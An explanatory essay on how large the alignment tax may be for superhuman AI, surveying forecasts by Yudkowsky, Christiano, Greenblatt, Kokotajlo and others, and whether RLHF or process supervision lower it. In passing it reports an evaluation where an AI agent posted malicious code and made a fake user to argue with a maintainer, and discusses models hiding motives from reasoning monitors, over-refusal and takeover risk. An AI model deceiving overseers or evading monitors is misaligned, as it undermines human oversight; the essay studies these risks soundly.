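# How large will the alignment tax be for superhuman AI?

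## What is the alignment tax, and what changes beyond human level?

The alignment tax is the extra money, computing power or time needed to build an aligned AI system rather than an equally capable unaligned one. It can also take the form of worse performance. Researchers disagree widely about how large the tax will be for superhuman AI, meaning AI whose work on important tasks is better than humans can produce or reliably check.

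The size of the alignment tax depends partly on how alignment is defined. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gives a narrow definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*. He says that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who wants to help but misunderstands the request is still aligned in this sense. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds of alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Goal alignment concerns whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is the ability to hold to general principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar, and to do so whether or not the AI believes anyone is supervising it. The tax may be smaller for a developer who wants only goal alignment than for one who wants both, so two estimates can differ because they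 assume different definitions.

The aligned system is compared with an unaligned baseline, which is what the same developer could build with the same ideas and resources if it ignored alignment. Usually nobody builds this baseline, so researchers substitute the pretrained model, a text predictor that hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. This substitute is imperfect because a developer with no interest in alignment would still train its product to be useful.

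The entry on the alignment tax at LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, describes two extremes, "No Tax" and "Max Tax". With no tax, aligning a system requires no sacrifice, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment destroys all of the system's usefulness, and the only choices are an unaligned AI or no AI. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere between.

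Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the earliest use of the phrase to an August 2019 talk by Christiano, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". His overview slide, posted as *AI alignment landscape*, applies the tax only to alignment and not to work that makes a system more competent. This makes sense because any developer wants a competent product.

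Christiano also distinguished paying the tax from reducing it through research. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives two examples of work on paying it: persuading individual developers to accept the tax, and helping groups coordinate to accept it together. To reduce the tax, researchers can improve kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align until they perform as well as the others, or find ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. This research succeeds if it produces a competitive method, one whose results are close enough to the unaligned baseline that developers lose little by adopting it.

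### Three forms of the cost, and a way to price one of them

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He drew most of his examples from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned baseline. The first version of InstructGPT did worse than its predecessor on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI removed most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the later training. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing, and payment to the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The third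 form is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse its data and code and do it in three.

Performance losses measured in test points are hard to compare with money, so Leike proposed converting them into computing power at run time. Suppose the aligned model scores lower than the baseline on some task, but can match it by generating several answers and submitting the best. The tax is the extra computing needed to match the baseline. If the model must always generate two answers, it uses twice the computing, and the tax is 100%.

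Leike's second example overstates the tax. In it, the model must take the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and he multiplies four by 10% to get 40%. That counts all four answers, including the one the baseline would have had to generate anyway. Counted that way, the first example would come to 200%. Counting only the three additional answers gives 3 × 10% = 30%. A hundred tasks would take 90 single answers and ten sets of four, or 130 answers instead of 100. In general, the tax for taking the best of *n* answers on a share *p* of tasks is *p*(*n* − 1).

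The method works only if a person or program can tell which answer is best. Otherwise, generating more answers recovers no performance, and the extra computation at run time is wasted.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a more abstract definition, which Young believes is the first mathematical one. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which can be pictured as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each ability to another. The tax rate, τ, is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the ability directions, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If alignment training can move the model by at most a distance *B*, the largest gain in safety that leaves every ability unchanged is *B*√(1 − τ). This gain is *B* when τ is 0, 0.8*B* when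 τ is 0.36, and zero when τ is 1.

The rate measures how entangled safety and an ability are. Because squaring discards the sign, the rate can equal 1 even when the two point the same way and rise together. A high rate therefore need not mean a large loss of ability. Young reads a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of ability, which is a stronger claim than the equations support.

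### Why costs measured today may not carry over

The same theory gives one reason to expect the tax to fall as models grow. Young splits the rate into a fixed part, which arises where safety and an ability are related in the data, and an accidental part, which arises because a model of limited size must crowd unrelated features together. The accidental part is roughly the number of unrelated abilities divided by the number of dimensions, so doubling the dimensions halves it but leaves the fixed part unchanged. If the number of abilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the accidental part doesn't shrink either. Young proposes testing this by plotting the rate for each task against model size to see which rates level off.

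All of this assumes that someone can find the safety direction, which requires knowing which of a model's outputs are safe. For most of what present models do, people can tell by reading the record of what the model did. A reviewer spots a lie or a rigged test, changes the training, and reads the next record to see whether the change worked. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that today's systems are manageable because of this loop. With a system smarter than its overseers, Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), "you have no way of obtaining ground truth", because its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch.

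Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, agrees on this point, although he is far more hopeful overall. He describes current alignment work as being "on easy mode". Writing training examples, reviewing behaviour and judging whether a new version is better than the last all depend, he says, on people being able to read a model's output. He expects that without this ability, the work will resemble improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. The news site Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, reports that both men say nobody has yet seen how current methods perform on systems smarter than humans.

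A measured alignment tax can mislead in two ways. The method may keep working but require more effort, as it would if reviewers needed ten hours for a judgment that now takes one. Or it may stop working, in which case its measured tax doesn't indicate how large the tax of a replacement would be. Leike raised the second problem in 2022. He described how OpenAI had cut its alignment work from nine months to three, but added that this would not shorten the delay for future models, because at some level of capability the same techniques no longer align them.

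We will lose ground truth for some tasks sooner than for others. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, however unfamiliar the idea behind it, and a timing test can show whether a new program is faster than the old one. It is harder to judge work that has no such test, such as a research plan that may be subtly misconceived. Leike calls such work "hard fuzzy tasks" and includes alignment research in the category.

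Models may already be reaching this boundary. Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and Leike said much the same in January 2026. By September, Pachocki was saying that models were becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and that training results were harder to interpret as models became more capable. OpenAI's main check on how its models generalise has been to read the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable, partly because the models can do more without writing anything down and partly because they are better at manipulating what they do write.

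Hubinger distinguishes the problem of judging a model's work from the further problem of knowing whether the model behaves well for the right reasons, and so will keep behaving well when nobody can check. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far were easy to catch because they stated their motives in their written reasoning or misbehaved openly in tests designed to tempt them. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such motives better. If so, an estimate of the alignment tax based on catching these earlier models would be too low.

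Scalable oversight methods help people assess AI work that they could not assess unaided, often by using other AI systems. In a simple version, one model writes a long program and a second searches it for faults. The human reviewer can then decide whether a reported fault is real without having to understand the whole program. The approach works only if the second model can report the faults it finds and does so. Hubinger stresses that the approach must eventually improve without correct answers to learn from, since humans have none to supply for the hardest problems. He thought models were just becoming capable enough to make such methods practical. Leike reports that his own team spent a good part of 2025 on oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess was that the available test tasks did not reward careful reasoning, which would make them a poor trial of the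 methods.

### Required, expected and affordable cost

Someone who says the alignment tax will be small may mean that making AI safe will require little, that developers will in fact spend little on it, or that the tax will be small compared with what developers could bear.

The safety spending required depends on how capable the system is and how much risk people will accept. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) plots this as contours on a chart of capability against safety spending, measured as a proportion of capability spending. Each contour shows the spending needed to hold risk at a given level as capability rises. Where engineers understand a technology well, the contours lie close together, so a little more spending reduces risk a lot. Cotton-Barratt suspects they lie far apart for AI, because people have little idea how hard the problem is.

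The expected cost is a prediction of how much the world will spend on safety, and Cotton-Barratt's chart shows the risk at that level of spending. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model, built with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, of what determines this amount. Each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how it fares against its rivals. The amount a developer chooses to spend on safety may therefore differ from the amount needed to prevent a disaster.

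How large a tax developers could accept depends on how the AI is used. Leike thought that even a 10% loss in performance might be too much in a market where customers can easily switch suppliers. He cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. For AI systems doing alignment research inside a laboratory, where no customer is comparing prices, he thought a cost ten or even a hundred times the original might be tolerable.

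Some invented figures show why the distinction matters. Suppose safety requires 30% extra spending and developers are on course to spend 5%. If they could afford 50%, the obstacle is their unwillingness to spend more, which persuasion or law can overcome. If no developer could spend more than 10% without losing its customers, persuading one company achieves little. Either research must reduce the 30% that safety requires, or a standard that also binds competitors must raise the 10% that a developer can afford.

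### Three positions

Opinion on the size of the tax for superhuman AI falls into three broad camps. The first expects it to be low, or even negative, meaning that an aligned system would be more useful than an unaligned one. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that it is negative. Leike, whose view is similar, regards the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved, but he thinks people need only build a system that does alignment research as well as they do and that they can trust to continue the work.

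Others expect a workable solution, but one that requires developers to spend extra years on development or deliberately limit their systems. Yudkowsky titled a 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, where AGI means AI with general abilities at human level or above. Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme to P versus NP, a mathematics question still unsolved after decades of effort. He considers the Apollo level very possible and doubts that alignment is quite as hard as P versus NP.

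The remaining camp argues that no one can put a figure on the alignment tax yet, because no one has a method that would align a superhuman system, no matter how many resources the method used. Until someone does, they say, there is no aligned system to compare with the unaligned baseline.

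## What costs and delays have been forecast?

In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky claimed that a careful AI project will ordinarily take at least 50% or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less. He was comparing two projects with the same ideas about how to build AI and similar computing power. The reckless project cuts every corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The careful one belongs to a responsible developer that hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The delay is in serial time, the calendar time that passes however many people work in parallel.

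If the reckless project takes *T* years, the careful one needs at least *T*/2 more years or two more years, whichever is less. A ten-year project would be delayed by at least two years, or 20%, and a one-year project by at least six months. Yudkowsky did not specify when to start counting, which matters now that companies have spent years on the same line of models. If the count starts with the first GPT models, the minimum delay is two years. If it starts when a company hands its research over to AI systems, and those systems could reach superintelligence six months later, the minimum is three months.

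This is a modest claim, because a project could meet the 25% condition and still have an almost 75% chance of failure. A developer who wanted a 95% chance of success would presumably need longer. On Cotton-Barratt's chart, the figure would lie on one of the contours for very high risk. It is a lower bound on the extra time needed at that level of risk, and Yudkowsky gave no upper bound.

### Yudkowsky's comparisons with other engineering

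Much of his evidence comes from other fields. NASA produced almost bug-free code for some projects by reviewing it repeatedly and carefully approving every element, which he estimated cost a hundred times as much per line. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, kept their codebase smaller than those of some Linux projects and, he guessed, spent well over 50% more time on each feature. Engineers can't correct a space probe after launch, so they have to check it much more thoroughly beforehand. Surgeons take longer to operate on a person than they would on an equally complex plant if killing one plant in ten were acceptable.

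According to Yudkowsky, the extra time in such projects goes into additional components, rules that every part must obey, longer chains of approval and deeper testing. Sometimes the team must also reject a quick solution because it isn't safe enough.

He then listed burdens specific to AI. The careful team would build monitoring tools, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first. It couldn't rent computers from Amazon, because it wouldn't trust an outside company with the code. People would have to approve the system's major actions, so it could act no faster than they could review them. Before using it for anything important, staff would question it at length about what it predicted would happen. If something surprised them, they would stop and find the cause instead of trying patches until the system ran again. They would also have to reject some powerful designs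 because nobody could inspect them.

Yudkowsky did not base his claim on this particular list. He argued that people who don't fully understand what they are building have to strengthen all of it, because they don't know which part is close to failing. For example, nobody knew in advance that the O-ring seals would be the weak point of the Space Shuttle.

He also thought that people underestimate how long projects take. He recalled an experiment in which students predicted the same completion times for the average case as for the best case, and usually took slightly longer than their worst-case predictions. In a similar story from the history of AI, a professor underestimated computer vision and assigned it to two undergraduates for a summer.

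### Do the comparisons fit trained systems?

NASA's programmers could review every line of their code because people had written it. An automatic training process adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network, so a cost per line has no obvious equivalent. Developers correct such a system by changing its training data or how they score its answers and then retraining it, which can be quick. Someone who disagrees with Yudkowsky could reasonably treat OpenAI's cut in its alignment work, from nine months to three, as better evidence than NASA's code.

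The comparison with a space probe holds better for the delays that come from having only one chance. Testing a system, approving it and investigating surprises take time however it was built. OpenAI could keep these steps short because it could release an imperfect model, see what went wrong and correct it. The space probe is a fair comparison for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible, but not for a model like that. How long the careful project takes therefore depends on how much developers can learn from the systems they can still correct.

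Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, defends the space-probe comparison in *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. His impression is that most catastrophic bugs in the space industry occur when a normally reliable module produces a valid-looking but wrong output at a bad moment, rather than when something crashes. Soares finds it very plausible that the first generally capable AI systems will also divide their work among many internal modules. A trained network could well fail in this way. But his argument is about how such systems fail, and it gives little help in judging whether fixing them adds 10% or 100% to the schedule.

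The size of the expected tax also depends on which products are used for comparison. Yudkowsky chose mostly products for which safety is notoriously expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, used cars to make a similar point in a July 2026 podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said nobody can build a safe car while spending nothing on safety, because seat belts and airbags cost money. That is a good reason to expect some tax, but seat belts and airbags make up a small part of a car's price, so someone who starts from cars will expect a much lower tax than someone who starts from rockets.

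Christiano had a more general reason to doubt that alignment would be slow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he said that algorithmic problems tend to be either impossible or fairly easy. He said researchers can solve many of those that aren't provably impossible with a year of effort, and many of the rest with ten or a hundred. He named factoring large numbers as a rare problem that people have worked on for a long time without solving it or giving up.

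Christiano added that this pattern is weaker for messy problems, which are more likely to need a lot of work. Most of the items on Yudkowsky's list are messy. Yudkowsky wrote that even if the theory were easy, putting it into practice could still make development take 50% longer. The two positions are compatible because researchers might find the central idea quickly and still spend two years getting it to work reliably in a real system.

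### Soares's list of ways to lose a lead

Soares wrote his list in July 2017. He imagined a company, DeepAI, that had used large neural networks and reinforcement learning to build a system with general abilities. If DeepAI ignored the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year. He asked what might force the company to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

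In one example, DeepAI wants an alarm that sounds when the system thinks about a forbidden subject, but either no program can recognise the system's thoughts or the monitoring slows it down intolerably. In another, the team stops the system from thinking about ways to deceive people and finds that it can no longer ask its programmers clarifying questions. Soares allows many months for hardening the system against outsiders who might trick it into revealing its secrets, and several more for making its internal workings easier to understand.

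Soares gave no total, and the items shouldn't be added up, because he offered them as separate possibilities and found some more plausible than others. An introduction added when the list became public says that a careful group should hope to reach general AI with a lead of more than a year, including the lead from its unpublished ideas.

Some of these difficulties have proved milder than the list suggests. Current language models can ask clarifying questions in plain English, and developers can monitor them by reading their written reasoning, at least for now.

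Soares later said that the list misleads in the other direction, by making the problem look like a series of repairs. He expects developers to discover, using crude tools, that their AI is trying to kill everyone, and to have no idea how to change it. If they trained the AI until the tools stopped showing such thoughts, it would learn to have them where the tools couldn't detect them. In that case a one-year lead would not be enough, and a longer one would be enough only if someone used it to find a method that worked.

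### How much Christiano and Alfour expected developers to pay

In a December 2022 discussion, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, predicted what share of total investment developers would put into alignment. Christiano expected 5 to 50%, depending on how severe the risks looked, and Alfour expected 1 to 5%.

Christiano also expected concern about the risks to delay developers by three to six months if those risks looked significant but subtle. In a typical case among the scenarios he considered most dangerous, he expected a delay of one to two years. He thought anything longer would be hard for institutional, political and social reasons.

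Christiano's upper figure of 50% is a share of the budget, not additional time like Yudkowsky's. If the rest of the budget goes to making AI more capable, alignment spending equals 100% of capability spending under Christiano's figure and about 5.3% under Alfour's upper figure of 5%. Neither figure implies a particular delay, since alignment researchers can work at the same time as everyone else.

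Part of the gap between the two men's forecasts may come from how they define alignment work. Christiano was counting whatever he would call alignment work, and he predicted that Alfour would say some of the same spending wasn't real alignment. Alfour agreed, saying it was hard to tell alignment spending from money spent on public relations after a small accident. He also worried that funders can't recognise good alignment research, so even a large budget might achieve little.

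Christiano was more hopeful because he thought researchers could test their methods in advance. They could, for instance, set up a weak model that games its reward and check whether a remedy works. Alfour doubted that remedies developed this way would work outside the laboratory. A model that can take notes on the internet might store its knowledge there, where tools for examining its internals wouldn't find it. If Christiano is right, a given budget buys more safety, but neither estimated what budget would be enough.

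Christiano's predicted delays barely reach Yudkowsky's minimum. A six-month delay meets that minimum only if the reckless project would take a year or less. For a project of four years or more, the minimum is two years, which is the top of Christiano's longer range. Even then, the careful developer might have little more than a 25% chance of success.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In the 2019 interview, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future about 10% worse in expectation, a number he said he had made up.

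By late 2026 he was much more worried. He gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*). Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

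Training on people's ratings is a concern because it rewards a model for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example Christiano gave from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable.

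The following week, Christiano gave further estimates in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

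Christiano said that slowing down in the middle of rapid progress would be very costly and painful, partly because AI companies are not secure enough. If a company built a powerful system and then held it back for safety, someone could steal the system, or the techniques behind it, and carry on.

He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expects the fixes to take at least months, and possibly six to 12. He acknowledged that few people share his view. This delay would be separate from any time needed for alignment itself, although researchers could work on both at once. It would be at least as long as the three to six months he predicted in 2022 for risks that looked subtle.

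### How much time Greenblatt's plans allow

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes how much time for safety work different levels of political will would allow, using five scenarios, Plans A to E. With strong international cooperation (Plan A), the world has about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, only a small team inside a company works on safety, with limited computing power, and in Plan E there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

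The plans differ in much more than time, since Plan A also includes heavy investment in safety and a slower rise in AI capabilities. Dividing the difference in risk by ten years therefore would not give the value of a year's delay. Greenblatt's lead times describe how long developers could delay in each situation, and the risks are his judgment of what would follow. He estimates that a 7% risk would remain even with ten years of delay.

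In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander considers what companies could do without a global agreement. Those that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their combined lead allows, whether two months or six. They would pause at the last possible moment, when the AI systems helping with the research are as capable as they can be without being superintelligent. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can get a global pause in time.

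### The ten-year delay in *AI 2040*

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a detailed scenario for Plan A, with Greenblatt among its six authors. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues recommend this delay. They write in the introduction that, without an agreement, whoever wins the race will probably not have much of a lead and will not slow down alone.

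Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Greenblatt's estimate for his own Plan A is 7%, but it covers only the risk of an AI takeover.

Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that the ten-year pause is partly meant to spread power among more companies and countries. The pause can also continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so the ten years are not an estimate of how long alignment takes.

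The plan's main drawback is the wait for superintelligence, but the world still has advanced AI in the meantime. In the scenario, developers reach systems better than top human experts in the mid-2030s and pause there. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Devices for checking that countries keep to the agreement add little to the cost of each new data centre, perhaps 0.1 to 1%.

In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo also said he was confident that three months would be too short for alignment, which he thought would probably take more than a year. He wasn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and thought it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He found it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed could finish in a few years.

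He gave several reasons. A clever misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on quick tests. They may also have to stop and redo work several times as AI methods change. Some safety measures use computing power, which lengthens training runs. These are good reasons to expect more than a few months, but they give little basis for choosing between two years and 20. His more hopeful estimate also assumes that someone has already aligned the AIs that do the research, which is a large part of the problem.

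Some readers who replied to the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted a longer delay. A contributor from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, favoured either aiming for a delay of more than 25 years or restricting the supply of computing power, and thought such restrictions alone would often delay AI by 15 to 30 years. Another reader objected that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, making limits on large data centres ineffective. A defender of the plan answered that it is also meant to slow progress in algorithms.

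### If the tax stays high

*AI 2040* comes with an alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a world with no international agreement, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to 12 months. They advise the company to keep improving its AI until it is capable enough to take over the safety research. The company should then pause and spend most of its lead making the AI trustworthy, but keep some so that the AI can also proceed carefully once it is in charge. Even then, they say, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome.

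What happens after the pause depends on the size of the tax. If it is low, the leading company can give its alignment method to competitors, who will use it because it burdens them little. If it is high, competitors who are racing hard will refuse the method and will probably lose control of their own AI. They might also overtake the leader, which is still slowed by the tax. The leader would then have to stay ahead of everyone, persuade governments to require the method or stop its competitors, or sabotage the competitors itself.

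Slowing down may change the lead itself. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a case in which China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. If American companies slow down early in this case, they lose almost nothing, because China slows down too. Christiano warns that poor security puts a company that slows down at a disadvantage, but this applies later, once the company has built a dangerous system and is holding it back, because a thief can then use that system to get ahead.

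### The forecasts compared

The last column of the table shows whether each figure describes the required, expected or affordable cost.

| Source | Cost or delay | Conditions | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | At least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less | Chance of success above 25%; same ideas and similar computing power as the reckless project | Required |
| Soares, list of 2017 with later introduction | More than a year of lead | A careful group building the first general AI | Required |
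| Christiano, December 2022 | 5–50% of investment | Depends on how severe the risks look | Expected |
| Christiano, December 2022 | 3–6 months | Risks look significant but subtle | Expected |
| Christiano, December 2022 | 1–2 years | Typical case among his most dangerous scenarios | Expected |
| Alfour, December 2022 | 1–5% of investment | Developers continue to race | Expected |
| Greenblatt, October 2025, Plan A | 10 years | Strong international cooperation; 7% takeover risk | Affordable |
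| Greenblatt, Plan B | 1–3 years | US government secures the time | Affordable |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | 2–9 months | Leading company uses its own lead | Affordable |
| Greenblatt, Plan D | Limited computing power for a small team | Little support inside the company | Affordable |
| Greenblatt, Plan E | Almost no dedicated effort | Very little political will; 75% takeover risk | Affordable |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, July 2026 | 10 years, from 2030 to 2040 | US and China agree to slow down | Affordable, and recommended |
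| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox, July 2026 | More than 3 months, probably more than a year, perhaps more than 10 years | Aligning superintelligence | Required |
| Lightcone contributor, replying to the AI Futures Project | 15–30 years | Heavy restrictions on computing power | Affordable, and recommended |
| Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, 2026 | 1–12 months | Responsible company leads; no international agreement | Affordable |
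| Alexander, October 2026 | 2 or 6 months, as examples | Careful companies pause together | Affordable |
| Christiano, reported by Constantin, November 2026 | At least months, possibly 6–12 | Fixing security before further work on algorithms | Required, for security alone |

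## Can alignment make AI systems more capable instead of less?

The forecasts above treat alignment as a burden on developers. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that some alignment techniques make a system both safer and more capable, so developers would adopt them even if they cared only about profit. The best imaginable case, according to the essay, is a technique that removes the risk of catastrophe and improves performance so much that nobody can compete without it. No such technique exists yet, and the essay relies on more modest examples, chiefly training from human feedback and step-by-step supervision of reasoning.

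### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a text predictor into an assistant. For InstructGPT, OpenAI first collected examples of good answers and trained the model to imitate them. People then compared answers to the same request and chose the better one. OpenAI used these choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, it trained the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

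Later researchers found losses like those OpenAI had to repair in the first InstructGPT. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), RLHF made models worse at reading comprehension, translation and question answering, and the best remedy was to merge models, for instance by averaging a model's weights from before and after alignment, though a slight loss remained.

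Users, however, preferred the aligned models. OpenAI asked people to compare answers to prompts from its playground, a web page for trying out its models. On average, they preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 received worked examples. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* reports this comparison and explains that base models are hard to use because they aren't trained to help. For these users the tax was strongly negative, since a model less than a hundredth of the size gave answers they liked better. Leike cautions that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate requests.

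Anthropic found in 2022 that alignment training improved its large models, while those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. Its paper, quoted in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, suggests that "behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". Larger models learn new skills from fewer examples and forget less, so they can add this one without losing much ability. If that pattern continued, the tax would keep falling as models grew. But Anthropic was training the models on behaviour that people could rate.

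### What the aligned model should be compared with

The essay's simplest evidence is that GPT-4 is far more useful and far better aligned than the base model OpenAI made it from. Several readers replied that this is the wrong comparison. RLHF usually rewards both helpfulness and harmlessness. One reader argued that a developer who told raters to ignore harmlessness would probably get a more capable model, because it would refuse less. On this view, the unaligned baseline is a model trained only for helpfulness, and the InstructGPT result doesn't show a negative tax relative to that baseline.

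Another reader thought that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same here, since an AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned. This fits Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, so part of the dispute is about what "alignment" means. RLHF made models try harder to follow instructions, and nobody selling an assistant would want to omit that. This is weaker evidence about value alignment, the ability to hold to principles in unfamiliar situations, because customers don't necessarily pay for that.

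A further objection is that the money spent on alignment might improve the model more if spent on something else. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on alignment training that raises a model's test score by two points, or on better coding data that raises it by five. The alignment training improves the model, but leaves it three points below where the coding data would have put it. The essay accepts this reasoning but argues that some alignment techniques may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities. That is an empirical question, and comparing a model before and after alignment doesn't answer it.

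Even if most alignment work makes AI more useful, the nearest safe design for very powerful AI could still be much harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. A reader of the essay made this point, and its writers agreed that the average effect of alignment work on usefulness doesn't imply anything about the gap in difficulty between those designs. Their examples therefore give only limited support for a forecast about superhuman AI, because Yudkowsky and others who expect a high tax are talking about that gap.

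One critic went further and argued that RLHF makes alignment worse by hiding failures. It trains models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad, so a model can look better while its hidden faults remain. The essay's reply was that, without such training, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax or build bombs. Preventing this misuse is a real benefit, but the critic was worried about faults that raters can't see.

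### The rise and fall of step-by-step supervision

The other main example comes from mathematics. A developer can reward a model for reaching the right final answer, which researchers call outcome supervision, or for each correct step along the way, which they call process supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) favoured rewarding the steps, which encourages the model to reason in ways that people have approved and can follow. Rewarding only the answer can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. OpenAI reported that models trained with process supervision also solved problems better, so the method had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain".

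The experiment measured success at mathematics, and OpenAI expected an alignment benefit to follow. Nobody had yet shown, for example, that a model trained this way would be less likely to deceive its users.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. *The case for a negative alignment tax* treated o1 as the strongest evidence yet for process supervision, which means rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and o1 did better both at multi-step problems and at resisting attempts to make it misbehave. But a reader pointed out that OpenAI's public documents didn't show whether the company had used process supervision.

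Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1, and published its method. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as large-scale reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. A program can apply such rules with little compute, by comparing a final answer with the known solution or by running code to see whether it works. By January 2026, most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewarded only outcomes, according to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that models which score individual steps are often noisy and hard to evaluate.

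The reversal shows that a negative tax can be temporary, because it depends on the best alternative available at the time. In 2023 process supervision looked like the better way to teach models mathematics. Once developers found that they could train on huge numbers of automatically checked answers, a company that insisted on approving every step would probably have fallen behind. Most developers gave up the method and lost its alignment benefit. Process supervision may yet recover, since Liu and colleagues themselves propose a new form of it. For now developers have to decide whether to preserve readable reasoning for its own sake, even if that restricts how they design their systems.

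### How much reasoning ability safety training costs

Since 2025, researchers have measured how training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests affects their other abilities. They often call the resulting loss of ability a "safety tax", though this training mainly prevents misuse rather than aligning the model. An AI that helps a criminal write malicious code may be trying to do exactly what its operator wants, and would count as aligned in Christiano's sense. The experiments are still informative about alignment because they show how easily one kind of training can damage an unrelated ability.

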